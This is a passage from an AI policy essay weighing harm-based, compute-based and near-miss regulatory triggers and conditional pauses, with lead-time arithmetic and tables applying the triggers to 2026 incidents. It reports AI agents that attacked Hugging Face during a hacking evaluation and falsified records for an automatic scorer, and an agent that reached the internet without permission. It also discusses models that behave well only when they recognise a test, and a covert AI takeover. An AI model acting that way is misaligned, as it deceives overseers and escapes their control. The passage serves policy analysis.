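Premise 4 depends on how fast harm grows. Suppose that annual damage from AI has reached H when the trigger takes effect, that K would be a catastrophe, and that damage doubles every d months. After t months the damage is H × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to K gives the lead time:

t = d × log2(K / H)

Damage would have to double about ten times to grow from $1 billion to $1 trillion. If it doubles every four months, the government has about 40 months. The doubling time is an assumption, since nobody has measured how fast damage from AI is growing. The table compares several doubling times with the 18 months between the signing of the SAFE AI Act and the start of most of its measures, assuming the president signs it on the day damage reaches $1 billion.

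| Assumed doubling time | Time from $1 billion to $1 trillion | Annual damage after 18 months | Time left after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 80 months | $5 billion | 62 months |
| 4 months | 40 months | $23 billion | 22 months |
| 2 months | 20 months | $512 billion | 2 months |
| 1 month | 10 months | More than $1 trillion | None |

If growth is steady and damage doubles no faster than every four months, premise 4 looks fairly good. A government that waited would accept considerable losses, but it could still act before the catastrophe. If Congress started writing the law only after the trigger and took a year to pass it, only 10 of the 40 months would remain after the 18-month delay. A government that wants to wait for harm before acting therefore has a strong reason to pass the law now and leave its most severe powers unused until the trigger.

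It could also choose a lower trigger. Each tenfold reduction in H adds about 13 months at the four-month rate, so a trigger at $10 million would give 66 months. But small losses are common, and many would be unrelated to the path to a catastrophe.

The formula fails if the first event to meet the trigger is already a catastrophe. If the chance of an event exceeding a given size is inversely proportional to that size, one in 1,000 events above the $1 billion trigger would also exceed $1 trillion. If the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the size, about one in 32 would. Both curves are hypothetical, and there have been too few large AI incidents to show which is closer to the truth.

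Extinction fits the formula even less well. A system that could take control from people might have no reason to do visible damage before it was able to succeed. Waiting for a series of growing losses would then give no lead time, however low the government set H. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible for computer attacks by criminals, who have every reason to strike as soon as they can, than for a deliberate takeover by an AI system.

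### The triggers applied to 2026

The next table applies each kind of trigger to three events of 2026, using SB 53's values for realised harm.

| Trigger | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Attack on Hugging Face in July | Attack on the British ministry in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 calculations | Probably, before release | Probably, before the attack | Unknown, as nobody has named the model |
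| Official hacking test above a published limit | Possibly, but there was no published limit | Possibly, before the attack | Unknown |
| Near miss | No, since the known bypass came from researchers | Yes | Perhaps, if investigators confirm AI's role |
| More than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | No | No, on the reported damage | No, on the reported damage |
| Estimated expected harm above a limit | Depends on the estimator | Depends on the estimator | Depends on the estimator |

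A compute trigger would probably have imposed duties for all the identified models long before anything went wrong, while a realised-harm trigger would have imposed none. Neither would have alerted officials in July that one particular evaluation had become dangerous. The near-miss trigger would have alerted them, but only after the agents had attacked an outside company. It could have done so earlier only if it had also covered the incident in May, when the agent reached the internet without permission but did no known harm.

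It is unclear whether the attack met SB 53's exception for deception. The agents falsified records during an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking, not to produce deception. Most of the false records also seem to have been meant for an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that amounts to deceiving the developer. Whether an event like this counts could therefore depend on the trigger's exact wording.

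On the whole, the year supports premise 4 in a modified form. Smaller, observable incidents came before any known disaster, but a government could have used them as triggers only if it had defined them as such and required companies to report them. A rule that required $1 billion of damage would not have been triggered yet.

### Graduated triggers and conditional pauses

No single trigger does well on every criterion, so a law could combine several and attach more severe measures to stronger evidence. A model above a compute threshold would have to undergo tests. If it scored high on a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would have to improve containment and a second, independent test would follow. If the second test confirmed the result, or if a near miss occurred, the developer would have to stop for a fixed period while inspectors investigated. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*,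 Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) makes the related argument that lawmakers can deal with specific, observable failures without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming.

Requiring a second test to confirm an alarm can greatly reduce needless halts. Suppose that 5 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, it will produce 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two in three halts would be mistakes. If a second test with the same error rates must confirm the alarm, there will be about four correct halts and one mistaken one. However, about one dangerous model in five will get through, compared with one in ten under a single test. The calculation assumes that the two tests err independently, which is doubtful if a model recognises both as tests.

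A conditional pause lets development continue until a model crosses a stated threshold of danger, then stops it until the developer shows that the danger is under control. Supporters prefer this to an immediate, unconditional pause because nobody has to stop today, safety researchers can study more capable models, and people who disagree about the risk of extinction may still agree not to build a model that has failed a clear test. But an unconditional pause is simpler to write into law and harder for developers to manipulate.

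People on the precautionary side object that a conditional pause may come too late. Developers have to train a model before anyone can test it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test would never trigger the pause. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an alternative that more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. For perhaps ten years, chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run existing ones. This would be easier to enforce than a rule about what people do with their computers, since a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. But it would commit the world to a decade-long halt before anyone knew what the next models could do, and it would have to deal with the training chips already in data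 centres.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, extends her view of overregulation to badly designed rules, because she expects them mostly to slow AI down by accident. She also doubts that a halt would last too long, and compares people who fear this to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again. Her argument is stronger against carefully raising a threshold to spare developers than against careful design in general, because a badly designed trigger can also fail to take effect, leaving a government that trusted it worse off than one that knew it had no protection.

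Supporters of the observed-harm rule object that a conditional pause still relies on extrapolation, because a high test score is not harm. They can also point out that the developer has to prove its model safe before resuming work, which reverses premise 1. The reversal is easier to justify if the government first has to show that the model crossed a published threshold, and if the pause expires by default.

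Enforcement is another concern. At a panel in November, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on frontier training. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). As with the Ban Act, that objection is much weaker against a temporary halt.

Some sceptics might accept triggers tied to a known path to harm. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects the usual extinction figures and finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition. But it accepts that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, and it calls for examining how a catastrophe would happen. Near-miss reports would provide evidence for that examination.

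### How many deaths are acceptable

Another objection to any call to pause AI until it is "safe enough" is that nobody can judge safety without considering how many people might die, and that the debate lacks the data to do so. HeadTopics' Japanese article *AI開発一時停止への懐疑論* attributes this view to an unnamed safety engineer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, similarly says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*.

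The engineer is less convincing in alleging a contradiction between comparing AI to nuclear weapons and claiming that the standard methods of nuclear risk assessment do not suit AI. Two technologies can threaten harm on a similar scale even if engineers can list the failures of only one in advance.

It is fair to ask supporters of a pause for a number, and they could provide one. For example, they could propose limiting the combined risk of extinction from all AI developers to one in a million each year. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is 8,300 expected deaths a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100, spread evenly over the period, comes to about 400,000 expected deaths a year, or nearly 50 times the limit. Developers would at least know what they had to achieve, although nobody could yet verify that a developer had achieved it.

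Defenders of the observed-harm rule have to answer the same question. If a government will act only after 50 people have died or suffered serious injury, it has decided to accept casualties up to that number. The figure is easy to verify only because people count the casualties afterwards. Defenders still have to explain why certainty justifies that many victims, and what the government would do if the first disaster killed far more.
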